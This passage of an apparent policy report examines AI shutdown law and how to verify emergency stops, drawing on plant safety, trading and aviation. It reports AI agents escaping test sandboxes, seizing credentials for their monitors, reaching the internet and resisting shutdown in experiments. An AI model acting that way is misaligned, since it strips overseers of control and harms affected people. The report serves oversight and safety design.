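Korea's emergency shutdown law comes closest to giving a government the power to stop a running AI system today. Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which dates from 2020, lets the head of any central agency require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function. An agency could therefore order a company to use a function it was never required to build,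 and not having one might well count as good cause. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to implement the shutdown.

Perez doubts that the Korean power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the central government and no dedicated body supports it. Vietnam's law divides responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority, which can also order a suspension.

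None of the forty fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when to restart. None provides for halting an agent at several points at once, and none in force covers the servers an agent runs on, the chips or the power supply. China's 2026 measures partly address evidence by requiring a provider that stops its service over a major security threat to store the relevant records. Without these records, it would be harder to work out what the system had done, and therefore whether it was safe to restart.

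The United States has no federal law for stopping AI. Executive Order 14,409, from June 2026, creates a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government early access to their models. It divides AI security tasks among five sets of officials without naming a lead. Perez observes that none of these officials was involved when the government used export controls to force Fable 5 offline a week later. In September the president and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord that recommends audits and internal controls but has no provision for halting a system.

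### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a U.S. House bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system.

The bill would cover a company that meets three conditions. The company must operate an AI system whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million to rent. It must offer that technology to others through a hosted service or something similar. It must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

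The conditions exempt small companies, but they also leave gaps. A developer that only publishes its model's weights for download probably isn't offering a hosted service. A start-up's first powerful model would be exempt until the company had completed a full year of large sales, however capable the model was.

The bill would require covered companies to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the technology down. It sets no time limit for any of these. It also doesn't define "shut down", so a company could reasonably ask whether the term applies to training runs, derived models or tasks that an agent has already started on other people's computers.

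The Secretary could order a shutdown or a milder step after a "covered incident". The incident could be unintended behaviour by the AI that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. It could also be interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or a loss of control, which broadly means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Only the first kind requires a minimum level of harm, so a literal reading could include a programming agent that cheats on a test and hides the evidence from a monitor.

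The bill covers some steps of a shutdown path much better than others.

| Step | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Detect | The company reports a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it |
| Verify and decide | The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determines that an incident has occurred and issues an order |
| Act | The company takes the ordered action, which must be proportionate to the incident |
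| Reach every running part | No requirement to list or find copies, helper agents or credentials |
| Confirm | The company confirms that it has carried out the order, and the government checks through an audit, an inspection or technical records |
| Restart | No conditions |

The confirmation step is the bill's best feature because an outside check might catch an error like the checkpoint OpenAI missed in July. The company must also preserve the model's weights and technical records, which the check would need.

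Yet the bill requires no test or proof before an emergency. It tells the Secretary to publish standards for shutting down AI systems, but following them is voluntary. The Secretary could demand documents or open an investigation at any time, and could perhaps add a testing requirement when writing the detailed rules, but the bill does not require the Secretary to do so.

An exception to the penalties makes this omission worse. A company that broke the rules could face a fine of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. But if a technical defect causes the violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery, the bill doesn't treat it as a violation. A company that never tested its switch might discover a defect only when the switch failed in an emergency, and would then have 30 days to fix it without penalty.

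Even the larger fine might not deter the largest companies. A firm with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the maximum and keep more than half its revenue. The government could also go to court to enforce an order, which would probably matter more.

### June and July under the bill

Lawmakers cited the Hugging Face break-in in support of the bill, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). The bill probably would not have covered the break-in. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws), and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. The test arguably ended when the agents left their controlled environment. Even so, the bill may not have covered the model, which was an unreleased research model with no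 customers or revenue.

The exclusion may be an accident of timing. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. Congress could fix this by limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

Even under a corrected bill, an order would have come too late to end that attack, because the Secretary has to know which company to order and OpenAI had not yet recognised the agents as its own. An order could still have been useful later in July, when OpenAI was searching for the remaining copies.

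The Fable 5 order wouldn't have met the bill's criteria either. The concern was that people would misuse the model, and there was no sign that it had hidden anything, resisted a shutdown or pursued a goal of its own. The government could still have used export controls, because the bill wouldn't take that power away.

### The proposals in Congress and California

The U.S. House of Representatives recorded the bill's introduction on 23 July. By 5 October it had at least eleven cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, listed no roll-call votes. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

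Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed an AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and proposed a committee to study the subject instead. Kennedy refused, arguing that another study could cause further delay.

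Two days later Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed an executive order on AI safety. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the order doesn't itself require a shutoff. It calls for recommendations, which were due on 16 November according to Mills (2026), in *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names four advisers and two of the ideas under consideration: requiring an emergency shutoff for frontier models, and placing independent verifiers inside AI companies to check their safety frameworks and evaluations.

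Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revives parts of SB 1047, a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 specified what a shutdown must cover more exactly than Lieu's bill. It would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model, its training and every derived model under their control. A rule like this might have covered the checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked. SB 1047 would also have required developers to state in advance when they would use the shutdown, and extended the duty to companies that operate large computing clusters.

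Newsom released his recommendations on 18 November. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), they include letting state officials order the immediate shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous. This power would go further than SB 53, but it remains a recommendation, and Newsom leaves office in January.

Of the American proposals Perez describes, California's PAUSE Act had the clearest condition for restarting. The bill, which also failed to become law, would have required a chatbot to stop replying to a user who twice in 72 hours gave credible signs of being in crisis. The pause would have lasted until a human moderator had read the messages in context and decided what to do.

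### Should governments hold the switch?

A statement published by Rep. Lieu's office in support of his bill argues that no law ensures that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. This is largely true of the United States. Another supporter argues that developers who can stop their agents will release products faster and win customers from those who can't. If so, companies have a commercial reason to build good ways to stop their agents even if no law requires it. But OpenAI was already selling its models widely in June and still had no quick way to halt its own test agents.

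Opponents worry about how much a mandate would cover. Paul asked whether doctors would have to "build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis". Under Lieu's bill, most would not, because the duty applies only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue from AI. But doctors' software could still stop working if it depended on a model that the government ordered offline. TechRepublic raises the same concern about business continuity.

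The bill partly addresses this. It would require orders to be proportionate, and companies would need to be able to suspend a single account or pattern of use, which is narrower than the switch Anthropic had in June. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and measures such as moving users to a backup or an earlier version of the model. But the Secretary would not have to require these measures, so a hospital might have no backup to rely on.

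The fear of misuse is harder to answer because the bill's triggers are broad. At a developer running millions of agents, one of them will probably pursue an unintended goal on any given day. An administration that wanted to punish the company could cite that as a covered incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't reply within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could then ask a federal appeals court to review the order, but the court might take weeks to rule while the company lost customers every day.

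The government already has this kind of power in a less accountable form. It never published its June directive or disclosed a specific national-security finding supporting it. Lieu's bill would at least require a formal determination, a report to Congress and a way to challenge the decision in court. Anthropic, which had just lost two products to such an order, accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". For the bill to provide that protection, Congress would also have to stop officials from using export controls to avoid the bill's conditions.

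Kennedy would leave the switch with the companies, which removes the risk of political misuse. But the companies' record isn't reassuring either, as OpenAI's response to its June alert shows.

A kill-switch law could create a duty to have a working stop, a power to order a shutdown, or both. Most of the fear of misuse concerns the power, and the duty alone would leave the decision to shut down with whoever makes it now. Congress could require regular, witnessed tests of the stop while it continued to debate who else should be able to order a shutdown.

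## How do other industries prove that an emergency stop works?

Refineries and chemical plants have tested their emergency stops for decades, because a fault in one can stay hidden for years. Feldgoise and colleagues cite these plants' safety instrumented systems as an established kind of kill switch. Engineers can estimate how likely such a system is to fail when a plant needs it, and the estimate depends heavily on how often the plant tests the system.

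### Proof tests in process plants

A safety instrumented function has a sensor, a logic unit and a final device, usually a valve. In a fuel tank filled through a pipe, the sensor measures the fuel level, the logic unit compares it with a limit, and the valve shuts the pipe if the level exceeds the limit. The plant's ordinary controls should keep the level below that limit, so the valve may stay open for years.

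Some faults are obvious. If the sensor wrongly reads high, the valve closes, production stops and somebody investigates. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, classes this as a safe failure. A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to act. If the valve has seized open, nothing looks wrong, because it is normally open. Automatic diagnostics catch some dangerous faults, but the rest stay hidden until somebody tests the function or the tank overfills.

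A proof test is a periodic test to find these hidden faults so that a technician can repair them. The tester simulates a high level and checks that the valve closes. Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing*, give an approximation for a function with no backup:

average probability of failure when needed ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

Here λ is the rate of hidden dangerous faults and T is the time between tests. Just after a successful test, the chance of a hidden fault is zero. It then grows roughly in proportion to time and reaches λ × T just before the next test, so the average is λ × T / 2.

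Suppose a function develops 0.02 such faults a year, or one every 50 years. With yearly tests, its average failure probability is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01, so it would fail in about one emergency in 100. With tests every five years, the figure is 0.05, or one in 20, although the equipment is the same. (The approximation works while λ × T is small. The exact figure for five years is 0.048.)

This calculation assumes that the test finds every hidden fault, which is often unrealistic. HSE points out that some parts, such as canisters that release powder to suppress an explosion, can't survive a test, and that testing others would expose workers to toxic or flammable materials. Testers also miss faults when they check that a valve moves but not that it shuts tightly.

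Faults that the yearly test misses accumulate until the next overhaul. Suppose the test finds 90% of faults, and the others remain until an overhaul every ten years. The faults that the test can find contribute 0.9 × 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.009 to the failure probability, and the others contribute 0.1 × 0.02 × 10 ÷ 2 = 0.010. The total is 0.019, nearly twice the figure for a perfect test.

Green and Bell recommend recording the equipment's condition both as the tester found it and after repair. If a technician frees a sticking valve and then records a pass, the plant's owner never learns that the valve might have failed at any time in the previous months. They also recommend recording whether the function would have worked in a real emergency.

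A stop also has to finish within the time the process allows, just as an AI stop has to finish before serious harm occurs. If a reactor would burst 30 seconds after its pressure passes the limit, and the sensor and logic unit take 3 seconds and the valve takes 12, the stop has 15 seconds to spare. If the valve stiffens and takes 40 seconds, it will still close completely in a test but would close too late in an emergency. Green and Bell therefore include the expected response time in the test procedure and advise reviewers to check whether the response gets slower from one test to the next.

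### Three ways to stop a machine

Pressing an emergency stop doesn't always cut the power immediately. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for machinery, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for users of its robot arms.

| Category | How the machine stops | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once | Off |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, and then the power goes off | Off |
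| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop | On |

Cutting the power immediately can be the wrong way to stop a machine because a motor without power can't brake. Eaton, an electrical equipment maker, calls this an uncontrolled stop, in which the machine coasts to a halt unless something slows it mechanically. A heavy grinding wheel might spin for another minute, whereas its motor could have stopped it in a few seconds. A robot holding a steel plate with an electromagnet would drop the plate. But a controlled stop needs a working controller, so if the controller has failed, cutting the power may be the only way left to stop the machine.

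An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, both of which remove the machine's power, because a machine that keeps its power could start moving again. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* explains that safety standards still treat the emergency stop as a supplement to other protection, because it doesn't keep people away from the hazard.

Shutting down a whole plant may require an even more careful sequence. Perez uses the process plant as his model of a stop that has to happen in order. If operators shut off a reactor's cooling at the same time as its feed, for instance, they could cause the explosion they were trying to prevent.

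The same choice exists for an AI agent. Killing its process immediately resembles category 0 and may leave a bank transfer half finished. In a stop similar to category 1, the harness would refuse new actions, complete or reverse the current one, and then end the process. Pausing the agent while it keeps its memory and credentials is closer to category 2. A pause may be enough while an engineer checks an alarm, but the engineer shouldn't record it as a confirmed stop. A wind-down that depends on the agent is a poor choice if the agent might be working against the operator.

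### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated share trading resembles AI agents more closely than a valve does, because the software acts within milliseconds and people may struggle to work out what it is doing. For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large American broker, bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered. Knight lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. This account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings.

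Knight's order router, the program that sent orders to the stock exchanges, still contained code that the company had stopped using in 2003. That code originally counted the shares traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and didn't retest the old code, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new router software on its servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old code. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check. When customers' orders with that setting reached the eighth server, they activated the old code.

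Starting at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, 89 minutes before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 automatic emails to a group of staff. The emails mentioned the router and an error in the name of the old code. Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, 212 customer orders turned into more than four million trades. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control connected that limit to the router. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit and lagged when trading was heavy. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

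Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated the old code on those servers too and increased the losses.

A simple cut-off might have prevented most of the damage. One of Knight's trading groups had a cut-off that automatically shut down certain strategies if their losses passed a limit, but the router had nothing similar. Most of Knight's checks for mistaken orders came before the router, so they could not catch errors that the router introduced. The equivalent for an AI agent would be checking the user's request but not the commands that the harness is about to run.

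Knight had reviewed its controls, as the law required, but the reviewers mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Staff disagreed about whether some of the later reviews required them to evaluate a control or just note that it existed. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC found the certificate defective because having processes is different from having controls that meet the rule. AI developers' published frameworks deserve caution for the same reason.

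An earlier loss could also have prompted a broader check. After a weekend disaster-recovery test in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks accidentally kept using the test data on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### Rules for trading kill switches

The American rule that Knight broke requires brokers to block orders above pre-set financial limits, review their controls at least once a year and have the chief executive certify them. The SEC's guide for small firms, *Rule 15c3-5*, explains these requirements but doesn't mention a kill switch. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, says in its *Market Access Rule* guidance that periodic testing of the controls is the basis for the chief executive's certificate.

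The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to have a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. The regulation covers much of what an AI shutdown path would require.

| Step | What an EU trading firm must do |
|---|---|
| Detect | Generate real-time alerts within five seconds of the event |
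| Decide | Test that staff with enough authority can reach one another, including outside trading hours |
| Act | Cancel orders immediately, and disable a strategy automatically after a set number of repeated executions |
| Reach every order | Know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order |
| Confirm | Compare its own records with those of the exchanges and other outside parties |
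| Restart | After an automatic cut-off, wait for a designated staff member to switch the system back on |

Cancelling unexecuted orders alone would not have saved Knight, because its router would have kept sending new ones, and cancellation can't undo a completed trade. The automatic cut-off might have worked if Knight had applied it to the router. EU firms must also be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market.

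*Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's financial markets authority, ESMA, says that a firm can use several switches and procedures instead of one button connected to all its systems, as long as a single decision can withdraw every order at once. That seems a sensible standard for AI developers too, since their agents may run on many systems with different owners.

Exchanges provide a backup when a trading firm loses control of its own software. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires an exchange to cancel a firm's orders if the firm asks because it is technically unable to cancel them itself. The exchange must also be able to cancel orders when its order book contains mistaken duplicates or when the authorities have suspended trading.

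EU firms must test these arrangements every year. In one test, run outside the live system, they check that their controls, including the kill functionality, still work at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. They must also test their plans for dealing with disruption, which include how to shut down an algorithm and when to use the kill functionality. The firm's own risk staff write the yearly report, its auditors (if it has any) check it, and its senior managers approve it. The regulation doesn't require an outsider to watch any of this.

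A yearly test is too rare for software that changes often. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) therefore recommends that firms consider retesting whenever they change the kill switch's logic, the conditions that trigger an alert or a machine-learning component. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. AI developers have the same problem in a more severe form.

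ESMA makes two other points that would be useful for AI. It distinguishes soft blocks, which warn traders but can be overridden, from hard blocks, which traders can't override on their own. It also says that a firm using another company's algorithm should be able to suspend it without that company's consent. The EU's AI Act doesn't classify trading as a high-risk use, so these stopping rules apply to an AI system that trades shares because of financial law.

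These requirements don't guarantee good practice. After Nordic share prices crashed suddenly in 2022, ESMA and national regulators examined the controls that firms apply before sending an order. ESMA reports that most firms had built such controls into their trading, but often set them up and managed them in different ways, and not always robustly.

### The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon

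On 20 April 2010, gas and oil surged up a well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing eleven workers. The last defence was the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the seabed. It included a blind shear ram, a pair of blades designed to cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. If the rig lost its electricity, communications and hydraulic pressure, either of two control units on the preventer was supposed to close the ram automatically.

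Investigators couldn't examine the device properly until a ship raised it from the seabed months later. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, reported in 2014 that both control units had wiring faults and failed batteries. One unit couldn't have worked. In the other, a wiring fault should have prevented the ram from closing, but a weak battery happened to cancel out the fault. The board concluded that this unit probably did close the ram on the night of the explosion.

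The ram still didn't seal the well. The pressure had buckled the drill pipe and pushed it off centre, so the blades punctured the pipe without closing it off completely. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. An earlier forensic study for the federal government also attributed the failure to the buckled pipe, but concluded that the ram had closed two days later, when an underwater robot triggered it. Experts disagreed about when the emergency stop had operated even though they could examine the device.

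The crew had tested the preventer regularly without discovering the wiring faults. The backup unit added less protection than it should have, because the same organisations maintained both units and both had deteriorated unnoticed. If each unit failed in one emergency out of 100, both would fail together in one out of 10,000, but only if their failures were independent. A test of the wiring alone would also have missed the buckled pipe, because the emergency caused the buckling. Green and Bell write that one reason proof tests miss faults is that they aren't run under normal operating conditions, and the conditions of a blowout are even harder to reproduce.

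### Returning the 737 MAX to service

Deciding when to restart can be as hard as stopping. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS relied on a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That December, the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The second crash came three months later. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA did so two days after that.

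The grounding in the United States lasted 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time it detected a problem. FAA pilots tested the changes in simulators and in flight rather than relying on Boeing's statement that they were enough. In June 2019, a simulator test revealed a different danger, in which a fault in a flight-control computer could move the tail surface and leave pilots too little time to recover. Boeing then had to redesign how the aircraft's two computers checked each other.

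When the FAA lifted the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in November 2020, Boeing had fixed the design, but airlines still had to meet conditions for every aircraft and crew before returning a plane to service. They had to install the new software, separate some wiring, test the sensors, make a flight without passengers and train their pilots in a simulator.

OpenAI, by contrast, resumed its paused evaluations in July 2026 after about two days, once it had closed the one hole it knew about. A twenty-month pause would be far too long for most AI incidents, and an internal test doesn't carry the same risks as a passenger flight. But the simulator result shows the value of testing for faults beyond the one that caused the stop. Even such proof has limits. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing, and the work on MCAS had given nobody a reason to check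 them.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers could adopt most of these practices. They could test a stop from the alarm to the final halt, time it, record what failed before repairing it, and restart only after testing the repair. The failure-probability formula is harder to use because nobody has good figures for how often an AI shutdown path develops hidden faults.

Plants get these figures by observing many similar devices. Green and Bell give an example in which 750 devices had 14 dangerous failures over ten years, or about 0.0019 per device per year. An AI developer may have only one shutdown path of a given design. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 100 attempts, the developer would need about 300 successful tests in a row, which would take 25 years at one test a month. Automated tests could run every hour, but if they woke the on-call staff each time,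 the staff would soon stop responding as they would in an emergency.

The software would also change long before the 25 years were over. The formula assumes that faults appear at a steady rate, as they roughly do when parts fail at random, but a software update can break a stop at once. Suppose a developer updates its systems every week, and each update has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking the shutdown path. With one test a year, the path would be broken about 2.6% of the time on average. Testing after every update could reduce that to almost nothing, if the test caught the fault. Knight installed its faulty update only days before the losses, so a yearly test would almost certainly have taken place before the fault existed.

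A valve also cannot interfere with the system that closes it, but an AI agent might interfere with its own shutdown, as some models have in experiments. Failure would then be more likely when the operator needs the stop, so an average failure rate from routine tests could be far too optimistic, especially if the model recognises the tests. An emergency can also disable a mechanical stop without deliberate interference, as the buckled pipe on the Deepwater Horizon shows.

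Part of the answer in process plants is to keep the protective system separate from whatever it protects against. HSE recommends physical separation, different kinds of technology and independent maintenance, so that one cause can't disable several defences at once. It also prefers simple devices to complicated ones. OpenAI's monitoring was not separate enough in July, when the company's agents obtained credentials for the sensors monitoring them.

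## What would a verified shutdown path for AI require?

Song and colleagues define verification as providing justifications or guarantees that a system meets its specification, so a shutdown path needs a specification before anyone can verify it. The owner of a process plant can specify, for example, that an emergency stop must close a valve within 15 seconds of the pressure passing a limit, and a tester can check whether it does. AI developers are rarely as specific. Nobody can test the statement "we can shut down our models", because it leaves out which copies would be shut down, how quickly, and who would check.

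A testable shutdown claim might be that within 60 minutes of a severe alert, at any hour, every agent, helper, credential and scheduled job in an evaluation has stopped working, and that network records kept outside the evaluation confirm this. The claim would be false if even one helper were still running after 61 minutes.

### Seven claims to test

A specification like this contains several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

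| Claim | Evidence for it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous behaviour triggers an alert | Harmless imitations of that behaviour set off alerts within a stated time | An imitation runs to the end unnoticed |
| Someone, or some mechanism, has authority to act at any hour | Staff paged at random hours end a run without seeking approval | The person paged has to find a manager first |
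| The stop works without the model's cooperation | It ends a program written to ignore every request | The program carries on |
| The stop reaches every part | All planted helpers, jobs and credentials stop working | One of them still works |
| Outside records confirm the halt | Network, database and billing records show no further activity | Activity continues after the all-clear |
| The logs survive | Investigators can reconstruct the events from records the agent couldn't change | The records have gaps or false entries |
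| The system restarts only when the cause is gone | The original fault and variations on it all fail on the repaired system | A variation succeeds |

The claim about authority can be false even if the equipment works perfectly, because the law may not permit the shutdown. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to a runaway AI system at short notice. If the system's operator refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court.

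A stop can also pass a test and then fail in use. In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) built a toy agent that would loop forever, with simulated costs, and tried several ways to stop it. In the first experiment, the agent's program checks a flag before each action and halts if the flag is on. The flag is an environment variable, a setting that a program receives when it starts. If a tester switched on the flag and then started the agent, the agent would halt at once. But changing the setting from outside doesn't affect a program that is already running, so the switch would fail in an emergency. Hemingway notes that a real product should keep the flag in a separate service, which would solve this problem. The example also lets the agent run if the flag is missing, although Hemingway recommends switches that fail closed, meaning that the agent halts when it can't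 read the flag.

Preserving logs can conflict with stopping the system quickly. Perez points out that cutting the power may destroy or corrupt the records needed to reconstruct what happened. Without those records, nobody can show that the cause is gone, so the logs should be sent continuously to a machine that the agent can't reach and that stays on during the shutdown.

### An exercise from start to finish

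As of early December 2026, no AI developer or government appears to have published the results of a drill that runs from a planted warning to a confirmed halt. Published tests cover parts of the path, such as monitors, toy agents and models' responses to recorded sessions. A full exercise could work as follows.

The developer first lists everything that is running, including helpers, credentials, scheduled jobs and models derived from the one under test. Someone else then compares the list with records that weren't used to make it, such as the cloud bill and the register of issued credentials. This check can reveal machines missing from the list before the drill begins. OpenAI might have found its last checkpoint this way before 29 July.

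A small group of controllers then plants a harmless fault. They write a program that imitates a runaway agent by contacting an outside server the company secretly owns, starting helpers, creating a spare login and scheduling a job for 3 a.m. It should also leave messages where other agents could read them. Perez notes that the July break-in showed that this kind of channel is another place to intervene, and that no law he surveyed addresses it. The program handles only invented data and shuts itself down only after the observation period ends. If it expired during the drill, the responders would get credit for a stop they hadn't made.

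A scripted program is better for this purpose than a real model told to misbehave, because a model might refuse or recognise the test. But the script can't show how a model would react to an attempt to stop it, so the developer would need to test that separately in a sealed environment.

The drill's controllers draw its starting time at random from all 168 hours of the week and don't warn the responders. A few other people have to know, including someone who can intercept a call to the police or to customers. If a real emergency begins, the controllers cancel the drill.

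They also time every link. In this invented example, the fault begins at 4:10 on a Sunday morning.

| Link | What ends the interval | Time since the fault began |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The first alert | 6 min |
| Verify | A responder identifies the program | 31 min |
| Decide | Someone orders a stop | 52 min |
| Act | The main program ends | 55 min |
| Confirm | Responders declare that everything has stopped | 1 h 12 min |
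| Reach every part | The last planted item stops working | Not achieved; the nightly job runs at 22 h 50 min |

The all-clear comes six minutes after the 60-minute limit and is also wrong. A faster switch would hardly help, since the mechanism took three minutes and people took 46 minutes to verify the alert and decide. Reporting only the total time would hide this difference. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reported that an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours. The developer needs a better alarm if most of such a delay comes before the alert, and a faster decision if most of it comes after.

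After responders declare the shutdown complete, people who took no part in the response check for AI processes that are still running. They have to keep watching for at least as long as the longest interval between scheduled jobs, or they could miss a job that runs only at 3 a.m.

The planted items also help estimate how many real items the responders missed. Suppose the controllers hid 20 items, and the responders found 18 of them along with 90 real items that nobody had listed. If the responders found real and planted items at the same rate, there were about 100 real items, and about ten remain. This estimate is rough because, with 18 out of 20 found, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%, which would leave between one and about 40 real items.

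An outside witness should choose the time, start the clock and inspect the original records. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) describe a similar role for independent evaluators working inside a developer, and their group has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. The evaluators would test whether monitors cover every internal use of AI, would detect a rogue deployment and can be trusted. The proposal deliberately leaves out sandboxes and blocking, so an evaluator could confirm that an alarm works without learning whether any AI system would stop. The same evaluators could presumably witness the rest of the shutdown path, since they would already have access.

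### Proving that the cause is gone

Before restarting, the developer should reintroduce the original fault, along with variations of it. The variations matter because, in OpenAI's July restart, closing the original hole didn't keep the agents off the internet.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, stated in advance its conditions for restarting paused evaluations. During one of its cybersecurity evaluations, AI agents with internet access had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk evaluations and announced in August that, before resuming them, it would tighten control of internet access, monitor runs in real time and reassess its test design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had made these changes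 and could resume most of its evaluation work.

These conditions are better than just closing one known hole because they cover the design of the tests as well as the network. An even stricter condition would specify a result. For example, AISI could let agents resume work only after an imitation of the original behaviour had triggered the new monitor and been stopped.

The developer should repeat the full exercise after any major change, such as a new generation of models, a different cloud provider or a reorganised on-call rota. Smaller software updates happen too often for a full exercise, but an automated check after each one could confirm that the stop still reaches a planted program.

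### How many successful drills are enough?

Suppose the alert fires in 95% of emergencies, someone decides to stop in 90%, the mechanism works in 99%, and the stop reaches everything in 95%. If these links are independent, the whole path works in

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.80

or about 80% of emergencies. A perfect mechanism would raise this to only 81%, whereas improving the decision from 90% to 99% would raise it to 88%. Developers who spend most of their effort on the switch may therefore be working on the link that needs it least.

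Assuming independence makes little difference here. The path would work 79% of the time if the four kinds of failure never happened together, and 90% if they overlapped as much as possible. The assumption matters much more when a developer estimates how often the path fails from repeated tests.

If a shutdown path fails in a share p of emergencies, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5% and 59 tests, that chance is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So after 59 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1% takes 299 tests without a failure. If one test fails, showing that the rate is below 5% takes 93 tests in total instead of 59.

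A developer that passed every monthly drill for a year could rule out only failure rates above about 22%. But even a few drills are likely to reveal serious faults. A fault that breaks the stop one time in five has a 93% chance of showing up at least once in 12 independent drills.

The tests stop being independent when they share a cause of success or failure. Suppose a developer passes 59 drills on weekday afternoons, but nobody answers the page at weekends. The real failure rate is two days in seven, or 29%, although the calculation gives less than 5%. Repeating the same test many times on one afternoon has a similar problem. Statisticians often estimate the information in n tests whose results have a correlation r as equivalent to

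n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent tests. With 60 tests and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two.

Hourly automated checks could test the mechanism 299 times in under two weeks, though they would all test much the same software. The developer will have the least evidence about people's decisions, which were the least reliable link in the example and the one that failed at OpenAI on 27 June.

### Automatic and human triggers

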